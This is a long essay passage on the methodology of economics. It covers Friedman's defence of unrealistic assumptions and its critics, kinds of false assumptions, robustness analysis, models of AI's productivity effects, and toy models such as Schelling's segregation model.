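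Friedman also claimed that accurate prediction is the only relevant test. Mäki points out that people who examine assumptions are also testing predictions. If managers calculate marginal cost, they should say so when asked, and Hall and Hitch tested this prediction by interviewing them. The disagreement was over which facts a theory of the firm has to fit. Friedman could set the interviews aside only because he held that the theory is meant to explain markets, not managers' thinking. His test therefore depends on what he repeatedly called the "class of phenomena the hypothesis is designed to explain". If an economist can redraw that class after a prediction fails, no failure will count against the theory.

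Mongin (2018), in *La controverse*, thinks that Friedman's notion of an assumption makes sense only if we know which economic propositions he was trying to separate from which others. In the theory of the firm, Friedman followed Machlup in wanting to protect the form of the profit function and the principle that firms maximise it. On this reading, he used the word "assumptions" for the parts he wanted to protect, and had not found a general difference between assumptions and predictions. Friedman partly agreed, since he wrote that the same statement can be an assumption for one purpose and an implication for another.

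Friedman's most provocative claim is that important theories have unrealistic assumptions, and that in general the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic they are. He reasoned that an important theory explains a lot by means of a little, so it has to ignore most of what is going on. He added in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions don't guarantee a significant theory. Mäki still objects that, taken literally, the claim would make a theory better if it assumed that businessmen try to maximise their losses, since that is even less realistic. Friedman also put his point "less paradoxically", saying that the question is whether the assumptions are good enough approximations for the purpose in hand. This version is much more modest and close to Box's view, because it requires the economist to find out how much an error affects the result.

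### Samuelson's F-twist

Paul Samuelson attacked Friedman's essay in 1963. *Milton Friedman's Stance* (Hoover, 2004) quotes the view that Samuelson called the F-twist, which holds that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are accurate enough to be useful, and that the realism of its assumptions is "quite irrelevant to its validity and worth". Samuelson used only the initial because he recognised that he might be misinterpreting Friedman.

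His objection is a piece of logic. Let A be a theory's assumptions and C the complete set of their consequences. Every statement implies itself, so C includes A. It follows that

- if everything in C is true, everything in A is true;
- if anything in A is false, something in C is false.

A theory with false assumptions therefore cannot have only true consequences. An economist who praises a theory's consequences while admitting that its assumptions are false must have left out some of the consequences.

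The objection's logic is valid, but it doesn't prove that Friedman contradicted himself. He explicitly required accuracy only in D, the part of the theory's consequences C that concerns the phenomena the theory is designed to explain. False assumptions can imply a true D, just as "Paris is in Italy, and Italy is in Europe" implies that Paris is in Europe. Similarly, the false statement that the chair-maker calculates her marginal cost might lead an economist to predict correctly that she will keep her price the same when the rent goes up.

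Samuelson also argued that if only D is true, economists should keep D and drop the rest of the theory, since the false remainder adds nothing to the theory's merits. Friedman's essay contains material for a reply. He noted that one could replace the sunlight hypothesis with a list of rules for a tree in a level field, a tree on a northern slope, and so on. The hypothesis summarises those rules and, unlike a list of observed regularities, shows how to extend them to a tree in a position nobody has studied. In 1964 Machlup also argued that a theory has to be wider than any of the consequences economists draw from it, and he pointed out that Samuelson's own work on international trade used assumptions that no real economy satisfies.

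But this reply creates a problem for Friedman. An economist who uses false assumptions to predict something new is no longer relying only on consequences she has found to be true. By Samuelson's logic, some of the theory's consequences must be false, so she needs a reason to think the new prediction isn't one of them.

### Senses of "unrealistic"

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, complained in 1963 that Friedman used "unrealistic" in several senses. A statement can be unrealistic because it leaves out some details of its subject, as every statement does. It can also be false, or very unlikely given the evidence. Or it can describe a pure case that never quite occurs, such as a market in which every seller offers exactly the same product. Friedman's wheat example shows only that the first kind is unavoidable. It doesn't justify saying that managers calculate marginal cost when they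 don't.

Mäki makes the same objection. An economist has to leave out details such as the traders' eye colour, but she doesn't have to assert that traders maximise their returns if she has good evidence that they don't.

Friedman's best reply is that he was making an "as if" claim. He asserted that firms and leaves end up where they would if managers calculated and leaves knew physics, which may well be true. Evidence that managers and leaves do no such thing doesn't contradict this claim. This answers the charge of falsehood, and it also answers Hall and Hitch if the theory is only about what firms do.

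If we judge a model by its predictions alone, we can't tell when it will stop being accurate. Friedman hypothesized that leaves are positioned as if each one moved to get the most sunlight. He said he didn't know in what circumstances this would hold, but he expected them to depend on things like the kind of tree and the soil, and not on whether leaves can move from place to place. He seems to be wrong about that. If someone puts up a high fence on the south side of a tree this morning, the hypothesis implies that the leaves will have rearranged themselves by lunchtime. Anyone who knows that leaves can't move from place to place would expect this prediction to fail even before testing it.

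### Looking under the bonnet

In a 1992 essay, the philosopher Daniel Hausman turned this kind of case into a general objection. In his example, a buyer wants a used car that will run safely, cheaply and comfortably. Someone tells him that because he cares only about performance, a road test is the only relevant evidence and he needn't look under the bonnet. This is bad advice because a road test shows how the car performed for half an hour on certain roads, and the buyer wants to know how it will perform next winter. If he could see all its future journeys, he would have no reason to inspect the engine. Since he can't, finding a cracked hose would help him predict problems that the road test didn't reveal.

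Hausman thought Friedman made the same mistake. Friedman concluded that, because a good theory gives accurate predictions, checking predictions is the only way to recognise one. But economists have checked only some of a theory's predictions, and they usually want to use the theory for the ones they haven't checked. Knowing which assumptions are false helps them judge whether the theory will work in new conditions, and repair it if it doesn't. The economist Robert Lucas had already made a related criticism in 1976 of the models governments used to predict the effects of policy.

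One of Friedman's own examples supports Hausman. Friedman predicted that economists could estimate the effect of a permanent rise in the cigarette tax quite well by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors who all make the same product. He said this treatment would have failed for wartime price control. Costs must have risen, so perfect competitors, unable to raise their prices, would have produced less. The manufacturers largely kept to the legal prices but produced substantially more, because each wanted to protect its brand and market share. Friedman wrote that people would "doubtless" have recognised this before the event. If so, they would have needed to know that the firms sold distinct brands and cared about them, and therefore that the assumption of identical products was false in a way that mattered.

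Friedman could answer that this knowledge also came from observing behaviour. A mechanic worries about a cracked hose because other cars with cracked hoses have broken down. Friedman allowed that assumptions can supply indirect evidence when they are themselves implications about another class of phenomena, and he thought the weight of that evidence depends on how closely the two classes are related. He also accepted that people may have to make a judgement before anyone can test the prediction itself. This reply concedes most of what Hausman wanted. They still disagree about how much weight to give to inspecting a model's assumptions, which depends on the case. A shop that has checked hundreds of weekly forecasts against its actual sales can largely ignore the assumptions, but a government considering a tax that no country has tried has no such record and so has more reason to inspect them.

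The economist Lawrence Boland defended Friedman in a different way in 1979. He read the essay as instrumentalism and argued that it was logically sound. True assumptions are sufficient but not necessary for true conclusions, so someone who wants only useful conclusions does not need to establish that the assumptions are true. Boland thought that most critics had demanded truth from Friedman when he was seeking usefulness, and that a fair criticism would have to show that instrumentalism fails by its own standard.

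Boland's argument is a good answer to the charge that Friedman's position is illogical, but Hausman's criticism meets Boland's condition. Hausman's car buyer wants a car that runs, whether or not anyone's theory of engines is true. If he ignores the engine, he is more likely to buy a car that doesn't run.

### Was Friedman an instrumentalist?

Boland assumed that Friedman was an instrumentalist, as critics such as Samuelson largely did. The economist Hoover thinks they were mistaken. He calls Friedman a causal realist, someone who believes that science should discover the true causal mechanisms behind what we observe. Hoover's main evidence comes from Friedman's work on money with Anna Schwartz.

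In a 1963 paper, Friedman and Schwartz imagined finding that the output of dressmakers' pins had risen and fallen ahead of the American economy for ninety years and was closely correlated with consumer spending. They said that even this would not persuade them to adopt a pin theory of the business cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy, they could not think of any way pins could have such an effect, and no serious student of the subject had ever proposed such a theory. The last reason is weak, but the other two concern how an economy works. Someone who judged a theory only by whether its implications matched the facts would have had no grounds to reject the pin theory.

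Friedman and Schwartz's *A Monetary History of the United States* supports the same conclusion. They examined institutions and the motives of particular officials in detail, and argued that the collapse of the early 1930s would have been less severe if Benjamin Strong, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had not died in 1928. Hoover argues that such claims about what might have happened make sense only if the economy has a real causal structure that would have produced a different result.

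Friedman's essay partly supports Hoover's reading. Friedman wrote that a theory should "abstract essential features of complex reality", and he praised Alfred Marshall for building an "engine" to analyse the world rather than a photograph of it. Hoover's reading fits the leaf example less well. He says Friedman wanted readers to prefer an explanation in terms of the mechanism that makes trees behave as they do. Friedman did prefer that explanation, but for its generality, and he expressly denied that its realism was the reason. Hoover also assumes, without trying to prove it, that Friedman and Marshall shared a view of method, and he sets out to explain that view. He has shown that Friedman cared about mechanisms as a monetary economist, but Friedman could still have written an essay that overstated how little they matter.

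Mäki examines Friedman's text rather than trying to establish what he believed, and finds an "F-Mix" of ambiguous and partly inconsistent ingredients from which readers can assemble several different positions. Friedman presents unrealistic assumptions as harmless in some passages and as a virtue in others. Although he said that theories should be judged by their predictions, he criticised Edward Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition (in which many firms sell similar but distinct products) largely because economists had adopted it for its realism. Mäki observes that Friedman cited no failed predictions against it. Hoover, who is more sympathetic on this point, explains that in Friedman's view a theory that makes each firm's product essentially different leaves no way to group firms into industries, and without industries economists can't form the general rules that predictions require.

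Mäki also finds two uses of "as if" in the essay. In the conclusion, Friedman said that phenomena behave as if they occurred in a simplified world containing only the forces the theory treats as important. A realist can accept this, because those forces may be real even though their isolation is imaginary. In the leaves example, however, the force itself is imaginary, because leaves do not deliberately seek sunlight. Mäki builds a realist version of the essay around the first use, which suits his view that false assumptions can help isolate a true cause. In that version, profit-seeking would have to be a real motive of firms, because it is the cause the theory describes, so surveys of managers would become relevant again.

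This position is more defensible than the one economists usually attribute to Friedman, but Mäki openly calls his work rewriting. He says his version will ignore the passage about the leaves, and he acknowledges that he already held the picture of economics he finds in the essay. Friedman sent him comments on the paper but never publicly endorsed or rejected any interpretation, having decided not to intervene in how people read the essay.

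Most economists never took up the realist version. Hoover thinks the average economist read the essay as permission to ignore whether assumptions are true and ask only whether people act "as if" they were. He found that the share of econometrics articles using causal language fell after the war, bottomed out around 1980 and then recovered, while references to Friedman's method followed almost the opposite pattern. He warns that the relationship may not be causal, but still concludes that the essay helped to suppress talk of causes, to the extent that the common reading encouraged formal theory for its own sake. That conclusion needs more evidence than two curves moving in opposite directions, as Friedman and Schwartz's remarks about pins show.

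## When a false assumption does no harm

Friedman and his critics mostly argued about unrealistic assumptions as if they were all of one kind. In *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory* (1981), the philosopher of science Alan Musgrave distinguished three kinds, and he thought Friedman's mistake was to treat them as one. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect on the phenomenon to matter. A domain assumption states where a theory applies. A heuristic assumption makes a theory easier to develop. The same words can express any of the three, so a critic who shows that the words are literally false may not have contradicted anything the modeller meant.

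### One sentence about a falling ball

A physics teacher drops a steel ball from a window 10 metres up and tells her class to suppose that there is no air resistance. The ball's landing speed is then

v = √(2gh),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second per second) and h is the height. This gives 14 metres a second, whatever the ball is made of.

There is air outside the window, and how much it matters depends on the ball's terminal speed u, at which air resistance balances the ball's weight and it stops accelerating. If air resistance grows with the square of the speed, the landing speed is

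v = u × √(1 − e^(−2gh/u²)).

A steel ball 4 centimetres across has a terminal speed of about 85 metres a second and lands at 13.9 metres a second. A table-tennis ball of the same size has a terminal speed of about 9 metres a second and lands at 8.6. The simple formula overestimates the landing speed by less than 1 per cent for the steel ball and by more than 60 per cent for the table-tennis ball.

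| Kind of assumption | What "there is no air resistance" means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Air resistance changes the landing speed too little to matter | Drop the ball and compare its speed with 14 metres a second |
| Domain | The formula is only for drops in which air resistance is absent or negligible | Check that it works for such drops and that this drop is one of them |
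| Heuristic | We will leave the air out for now and put it back later | See whether anyone puts it back |
| Tractability | The calculation is easier without the air | Try it both ways |

Read as a negligibility assumption, the teacher's sentence is true of the steel ball and false of the table-tennis ball, but this depends on the height of the drop. Dropped from a kilometre up, the steel ball would land at about 82 metres a second, while the formula gives 140. Dropped from one metre, the table-tennis ball lands only about 6 per cent slower than the formula implies. Mäki concludes in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* that negligibility depends both on how causes work in the world and on what the modeller needs. His example is the assumption that a country has no foreign trade. When an economist forecasts inflation for a central bank, this assumption is more likely to be harmless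 for the United States than for Finland, which depends more on trade. It is also more likely to be harmless for any country if the bank will accept a rough answer.

If the sentence is read as a domain assumption, the table-tennis ball does not refute it, because the ball is outside the formula's domain. Mäki, who prefers the term "applicability assumption", notes that modellers may adopt this reading after they discover that a factor they had neglected matters in some cases. This is legitimate if the modeller specifies the domain. The teacher could say that her formula is right to within about 1 per cent whenever 2gh is less than 4 per cent of u², which anyone can check before dropping the ball. If she instead redrew the domain after each wrong answer, no result could count against her formula, and the same is true of Friedman's theory of the firm. A domain assumption also reverses Friedman's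 claim that significant theories have unrealistic assumptions, because a theory that requires rarer conditions covers fewer cases.

On the heuristic reading, the assumption is meant to be relaxed later, and the equation containing u does relax it. Mäki calls such assumptions "early-step" assumptions. A textbook may assume a closed economy in its early chapters and introduce trade later, and readers can check that it does. A modeller's claim that somebody will relax an assumption in future is harder to assess.

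Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, later proposed the tractability reading to replace Musgrave's heuristic category, because researchers often make an assumption when they couldn't solve the problem without it. Mäki would keep the two separate. If a factor makes the calculation harder and is also negligible, researchers have no reason to put it back.

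Mäki's most useful amendment separates the readings by what they can justify. Claims about negligibility and applicability are true partly because of how the target behaves, so they can give a reason to trust a result. Claims that an assumption is temporary, convenient or good for teaching are true because of how researchers work. Mäki adds to this second group the claims that an assumption helps a paper get into a particular journal or makes a model more beautiful. All the claims in this group may be true without giving us any reason to believe that the ball will land at 14 metres a second.

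### When errors cancel

The simplest way for a false model to give a true result is for the factor it neglects to be small, as with the steel ball. A false model can also give a true result because its errors offset each other, as in the measure of productivity that Hindriks studied.

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow measured its growth as the growth of output minus the growth of each input, weighted by its share of costs. To calculate those shares he needed to know marginal cost, which nobody observes. He therefore assumed perfect competition, under which price equals marginal cost, and used each input's share of income instead. Hindriks thinks Solow didn't believe the assumption and made it because he couldn't measure productivity growth without it.

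Suppose that firms in fact charge 25 per cent more than marginal cost. If wages are 60 per cent of income, they are 1.25 × 60, or 75 per cent, of costs. In a boom, people work 4 per cent more hours with the same machines and technology. Output rises by 0.75 × 4, or 3 per cent. Solow's method attributes only 0.60 × 4, or 2.4 per cent, to the extra hours and counts the remaining 0.6 per cent as productivity growth, although there hasn't been any. If hours fall by 4 per cent in the next slump, measured productivity falls by 0.6 per cent.

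The errors in the individual figures cancel out when the figures are added up. An economist can therefore use the method without much worry to study how productivity has changed over several decades, but would be badly misled about what happens in booms. In the 1980s Robert Hall argued that this kind of error helped explain why measured productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions.

Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition, but had to assume instead that productivity grows at a constant rate, apart from random deviations. He thought productivity shocks contributed too little to booms and slumps to matter. Economists who believe that such shocks cause the business cycle couldn't have called them negligible, so to them Hall's assumption was at best a convenience. Werner Roeger removed it in 1995 by subtracting one measure of productivity from another, which eliminated the unknown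 growth rate from the equation. Hindriks treats this gradual removal of convenient assumptions as a form of progress, which is some evidence against the charge that economists don't care whether their assumptions are true.

Roeger relied on cancellation in another way. He needed figures for the cost of capital, which are notoriously unreliable, but he used them only to calculate changes. If every year's figure is 20 per cent too high, the percentage change from one year to the next is still correct. The same figures would mislead someone who needed to know the cost of capital itself. Cancellation is a fragile defence of a model because it depends on errors keeping their proportions or coming in opposite pairs. In a decade with more boom than slump, for example, Solow's errors would only partly cancel.

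### Isolating a single cause

Mäki defends false assumptions on the grounds that they can help isolate a true cause, and his defence holds even for the table-tennis ball. When the ball reaches its terminal speed, gravity pulls it down as hard as it did when the ball left the window, and the air pushes it up equally hard. A physicist who ignores the air would describe gravity's pull correctly but predict the wrong landing speed.

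This works because the forces add. Air doesn't change gravity's pull, so the physicist can study gravity alone and add the air afterwards. According to Lehtinen, in *Uskali Mäki's realist philosophy of economics*, Tony Lawson, a critic of mainstream economics, objects that isolation presupposes a kind of closed system that the economy doesn't contain. For example, if employees work harder for higher pay only when they think the pay is fair, a model without fairness hasn't isolated an effect of wages that will remain when fairness is added. Mäki himself gives labour markets as an obvious case to which models without fairness don't apply. Lawson's objection therefore has force wherever causes change one another's effects, but it doesn't show that they always do.

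Mäki observes that economists now usually say so when they assume that an economy is closed or that transactions cost nothing, but more often leave out fairness and the lasting effects of past shocks without saying so. Readers may not notice an assumption unless it is stated, and so may not ask what it means or whether it does any harm.

### Testing whether a result depends on a falsehood

A model with a false assumption can also give a true result when the result doesn't depend on that assumption. To find out whether it does, researchers change the assumption and check whether the result still holds. Levins proposed doing this in his 1966 paper by treating a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. He called a result that all the models produce a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In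 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments, and added that investigators should also find out where the results stop agreeing and why.

Weisberg set out a procedure for models in 2006:

1. Collect several models of the same phenomenon and look for a result that they share.
2. Find the structure that the models have in common and that produces the result.
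3. State the connection as a conditional: if this structure is present in the target, and nothing else interferes, the result will follow.
4. Vary the models further to find out when the conditional fails.

He applied it to a model that the mathematician Vito Volterra published in 1926. Volterra wanted to know why predators had made up a larger share of the catch at Adriatic ports during the First World War, when people fished less. His model made the obviously false assumptions that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators and that predators never got full. It implied that the two populations would rise and fall forever in cycles of constant size, and that heavier fishing would reduce predators relative to prey.

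If a modeller adds even slight crowding among the prey, the cycles die away, so that result depended on a falsehood. The result about fishing survives, and some bookkeeping shows why. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. Each year the prey stock grows at a rate g, the predators die at a rate m, and the boats catch a fraction h of both. When the populations are steady, the predators eat exactly what the prey stock adds after fishing, which is (g − h)V. If each prey eaten supports b new predators, the predators' births balance their deaths when b(g − h)V = (m + h)P. Therefore

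P/V = b(g − h) ÷ (m + h).

The amount eaten has dropped out of the equation, so it doesn't matter how fast predators find their prey or whether they get full. Increasing h makes the top of the fraction smaller and the bottom larger. If g and m are both 0.5, raising h from 0 to 0.1 cuts the number of predators per prey by a third. The result could fail if heavier fishing somehow made the remaining prey breed much faster, because the rise in g might outweigh the effect of the increase in h.

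### When all the models share the same mistake

Orzack and Sober, who criticised Levins's trade-off, also objected to this method in 1993. If we know that one of several models is true, then a result they all share must be true. But if all of them are false, it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence for the result. Three students could calculate the table-tennis ball's landing speed, one from forces, one from energy and one with a computer simulation. If all three leave out air resistance, they will all get the same wrong answer of 14 metres a second.

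In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed the mathematical models of group selection, the process by which some groups of organisms leave more descendant groups than others. The models had generally implied that group selection was too weak to matter. Wade found that they shared several assumptions unfavourable to group selection, and that these conflicted with the results of his laboratory experiments on flour beetles. Wimsatt used the case to warn that models can seem to support a conclusion independently when their agreement comes from shared assumptions.

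In a 2010 paper, *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni replied by dividing a model's assumptions into two groups. Some describe the mechanism that the modeller believes is at work, and others make the mathematics manageable. The models should share the first group, because the aim is to find out whether that mechanism produces the result. The second group has to vary, and the varied assumptions should not all fail for the same reason. For example, economists who study why industry gathers in a few regions often started from Paul Krugman's 1991 model, in which part of every shipment melts away in transit like an iceberg. Others replaced the melting with ordinary transport charges and used a different description of demand. Industry still clustered when transport became cheap enough, so the clustering didn't come from the iceberg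 assumption.

The three authors don't claim that this proves the theory of clustering. Robustness analysis only shows that the conclusion follows from the mechanism and not from a mathematical convenience, so the mechanism still needs support from evidence about real regions. This is a good answer to the objection that agreement among false models is worthless. Robustness analysis gives less protection against a convenient assumption that every model shares, either because nobody can do the mathematics without it or because nobody has noticed it.

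### Acemoglu's estimate of what AI will add

Economic models of AI raise both problems. The best-known estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who first circulated it in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, treats the economy as a collection of tasks and uses a version of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

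If a firm spends 5 per cent of its budget on tasks that become 20 per cent cheaper, its total costs fall by 1 per cent.

Acemoglu took his figures from other people's studies. About 19.9 per cent of tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with call-centre staff and with writers suggested an average labour saving of 27 per cent. Labour accounts for about 57 per cent of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the overall saving on them is about 15.4 per cent. The product is

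0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.0071,

or 0.71 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on an economics blog, stressed that this is the total for ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, since the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he put the gain at less than 0.55 per cent when he allowed for harder ones. He later revised the two figures to 0.66 and 0.53 per cent.

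The multiplication is accurate only to the extent that three conditions hold. The savings must be small. Prices must be close to costs, because otherwise the amount people spend on a task doesn't measure what it contributes, the same problem that mark-ups caused for Solow. And AI must affect productivity by making existing tasks cheaper, not by creating new products or speeding up research.

A calculation shows why the savings must be small. The true gain depends on how easily people can substitute the tasks that have become cheap for the others. They might need every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine, or they might switch towards the cheap tasks just enough to keep spending the same share of their money on them.

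| | Formula | Fixed proportions | Constant spending shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of spending, 15.4% cheaper | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.77% |
| 50% of spending, 90% cheaper | 45% | 82% | 216% |

With Acemoglu's figures, it hardly matters which description is right. If AI instead made half of all work 90 per cent cheaper, the formula's estimate would be far too low under either description, and the correct answer would depend mainly on something the formula leaves out.

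### Larger inputs and missing channels

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a much larger estimate from the same framework. In its experiments, consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different ages, and each year of progress in the models reduced the time a task took by 8 per cent. Projecting this forward gives an average productivity effect of 175.1 per cent, and the estimate for ten years is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or about 20 per cent.

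That is 28 times Acemoglu's figure. The larger productivity effect multiplies his estimate by about 6.5, and the rest comes from counting all the exposed tasks instead of only the 23 per cent he thought would be profitable to automate. But a cost can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the 175.1 per cent has to be a rise in output per hour, which corresponds to a time saving of about 64 per cent. Using 64 per cent instead gives a result of about 7 per cent. The formula is being used outside the range where it is reliable, because its answer changes from 20 to 7 per cent depending on how the same improvement is expressed. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt Acemoglu's 27 per cent, which came from older systems.

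The other dispute is about what the formula omits. Acemoglu's summary says that it holds so long as AI works through savings on individual tasks. Nobody objects to this as a domain assumption. But a reader who takes 0.71 per cent as the effect of AI on productivity must also assume that every other channel is negligible for ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. It argues that even a fairly mild change, such as a shift towards research that relies more on computing, could double productivity growth. A defender of Acemoglu could answer that discoveries take a long time to reach factories and hospitals. Either side may be right, but studies of call centres can't settle the matter, because the disagreement is about research and how its results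 spread.

Not all models that include research predict rapid growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. Growth is slower than one might expect because tasks are poor substitutes, so the ones that improve slowly hold back the rest. The column for fixed proportions shows the extreme case. If half of all work no longer took any labor, output would only double, because people would still have to do the other half.

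### Assumptions that nobody states

In 2026, other critics made the broader complaint that economists who model advanced AI vary the numbers but keep a picture of the economy so familiar that they never write it down. They gave Acemoglu's paper as an example. In this picture, consumers are people with fairly stable preferences, and owners keep their property because a state protects it. Machines are capital, which people own, and workers are labour, which nobody owns. But advanced AI systems might own assets and spend money on their own goals, influence what people want, or help decide who controls the state. Economists have left out these possibilities without comment, so readers can't tell whether they consider them negligible or haven't considered them.

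The critics' clearest case concerns comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain from trading even with someone who is worse at everything. A lawyer types twice as fast as her assistant, but her time is worth £200 an hour and his costs £15. She pays him £30 for two hours' typing rather than spend an hour on it herself. For the same reason, some economists expect people to keep their jobs alongside superior AI. But suppose the lawyer can run a copy of herself for 10 pence an hour. Two hours of the assistant's typing are now worth 10 pence to her, so she will pay him at most 5 pence an hour. The principle still holds, but he can't live on that wage. The conclusion about jobs assumed that a capable worker can't be in two places at once, which was too obvious to state when workers were human.

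The critics also calculated that if an analysis ignores ten considerations that could each reverse its conclusion, and the usual view of each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the whole analysis holds with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. This calculation is itself a model, and its answer is no more secure than those of the models they criticise. It rests on the doubtful assumptions that the ten considerations are independent and that any one mistake ruins the conclusion, when some conclusions would survive several.

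Some economists agreed with the complaint and blamed academic publishing, where they said reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and small changes to existing models are much easier to publish. A sympathetic respondent asked for examples of conclusions that fail, and pointed out that predictions of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for human workers, don't seem to depend on whether some consumers are machines. Economists could test this claim of robustness by adding AI consumers to the models. The example of the lawyer's assistant partly answers the request for examples, since the ability to copy workers does overturn a reassuring conclusion about wages.

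Economists can also state a doubtful assumption that they have chosen to err in a known direction. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) asks whether automation could pay for transfers to the whole population. Its model fixes the share of tasks that machines can do and assumes that no new tasks appear, which the paper calls a conservative benchmark. If the transfers are affordable under these assumptions, faster automation should make them more affordable, provided that output grows by more than the number of people who need support. The benchmark is conservative about technology but not about politics, because a society could produce enough to pay for the transfers and still have no government able to collect the money.

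## What an unrealistic model can explain

A false assumption harms an estimate of productivity growth if it makes the number wrong. But economists also build toy models, which are very simple models that show how something could work, and nobody expects accurate numbers from them. One of the best known comes from *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), in which the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling asked how a city could become sharply divided between black and white districts even if few of its residents wanted that.

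### Schelling's model

The simplest version has a line of people from two groups. Each person considers the neighbours within a fixed distance on either side and is content if at least half of them belong to that person's own group. Anyone who isn't content moves to the nearest place that meets this condition, squeezing in between two others. The discontented people take turns moving, and nobody tries to predict what the others will do.

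A round table makes a small example easier because it has no ends. Six doctors (D) and six nurses (N) sit down to dinner. Each guest wants at least two of their four nearest neighbors, two on each side, to have the same job as they do. Unhappy guests take turns moving, going clockwise from the first seat, and anyone with two equally near places to move to chooses the clockwise one.

If doctors and nurses alternate, everyone is content. A doctor has a nurse on each side and a doctor beyond each nurse. Then the guests in the seventh and eighth seats swap chairs. In the table below, the last guest in each row sits next to the first.

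| | Order round the table | Guests who want to move |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating | D N D N D N D N D N D N | 0 |
| After the swap | D N D N D N N D D N D N | 4 |
| A doctor moves | D N D N N N D D D N D N | 2 |
| A nurse moves | D N D N N N D D D D N N | 3 |
| A doctor moves | N D N N N D D D D D N N | 1 |
| A doctor moves | N N N N D D D D D D N N | 0 |

The doctor in the fifth seat moves first, to join two other doctors. This satisfies two of the other discontented guests, but it leaves the doctor in the third seat with too few doctors nearby, so he wants to move too. After four moves, all the doctors sit together and so do all the nurses. On average, three-quarters of a guest's neighbours do the same job, although nobody wanted more than half. Everyone would still be happy if doctors and nurses alternated, but no guest can restore that arrangement alone, because a doctor who moved in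 among the nurses would have too few doctors nearby.

Schelling tried this with 70 people in random order, 35 of each kind, who cared about the four neighbours on either side. After two rounds of moves they had formed six clusters averaging 12 people, and 81.5 per cent of their neighbours were of their own kind. He also used a board of 208 squares, some of them empty, and counted the people on the eight surrounding squares as neighbours. The average share of neighbours of the same kind rose from about half to at least 80 per cent. Changing the order of moves produced a different map with the same general character. He also found that smaller minorities form larger clusters, because chance creates fewer places with enough of their members to attract others.

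The model shows that sharp separation can arise even if nobody wants it. A map of a segregated city therefore doesn't reveal whether its residents are strongly prejudiced or have only mild preferences, because either could produce the same map, as could a discriminatory law. Schelling left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and he accepted that both might matter more than the process he studied.

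*The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of notes on the literature, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with the origins of racial segregation in America. Lenders, landlords and public authorities deliberately kept black families out of many districts there, so the model can't fully explain the segregation. It might still help to explain why segregation lasts after the rules that caused it are gone.

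### Reiss's paradox

If Schelling's model is so unlike a city, it is puzzling that so many people feel they have learned something about cities from it. Reiss (2012), in *The explanation paradox*, turned this puzzle into three widely held beliefs that can't all be true:

- Economic models are false.
- Economic models nevertheless explain.
- Only true accounts explain.

Reiss argued that nobody had found a satisfactory way to give up any of these beliefs. Three replies appeared soon afterwards, and each gives up a different one.

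In *On a paradox of truth, or how not to obscure the issue*, Mäki uses his argument about isolation to deny that the models have to be false. To judge whether a model is false, we have to ask which of its features the user relies on to represent something. In the Phillips machine, a hydraulic model of the economy, flowing water stands for money. The wetness of the water doesn't make the machine false, because only the water's quantity and speed represent anything. Similarly, Schelling wasn't claiming that families live on squares. He may still have been right that people leave when they are outnumbered, and that each departure changes the neighbourhood for those who stay.

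By this standard, a model is bad if it misrepresents the cause it isolates. Mäki therefore openly requires fidelity, though only to part of the target. But he argues only that economic models can be true, and treats how anyone could know that a particular model is true as a separate question. Someone who wants to know why Chicago is segregated needs an answer to that question too.

### Credible worlds

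The economist Robert Sugden doubts that Schelling's checkerboard model isolates any feature of a real city. A physicist can pump out the air to see how a ball falls without air resistance, but Sugden (2000) asks in *Credible Worlds* what would have to be shut out to make a real city such as Norwich like a checkerboard. He thinks Schelling constructed an imaginary city instead of simplifying a real one.

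Sugden's other example is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the market for used cars. Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from zero upwards, and each car is worth half as much again to a buyer. At a price p, only people whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on sale is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and

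1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

to a buyer. Nobody will pay p for it, whatever p is. No cars change hands, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof's theorem is about an imaginary market, but he wanted to persuade readers that sellers' better information also drives good products out of real markets. Sugden points out that deduction can't establish this. Schelling's conclusion about segregation certainly holds if people live on a checkerboard, come in exactly two colours and differ in no other way, but under those conditions it no longer applies to real cities. Robustness analysis might show that the result also holds on a board of triangles, but that is another imaginary city. To draw a conclusion about a real city such as Norwich, an economist has to make an inductive leap, much as she would if she had seen a pattern in several real cities and expected to find it in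 another. Sugden thinks this leap is more justified the more credible the model is as an account of what could have been true.

*How fictional accounts can explain* (Sugden, 2013) describes models as fictions that explain by being similar to the real world. Sugden therefore gives up the belief that only true accounts explain. In his view, a bad model describes a world we can't believe in.

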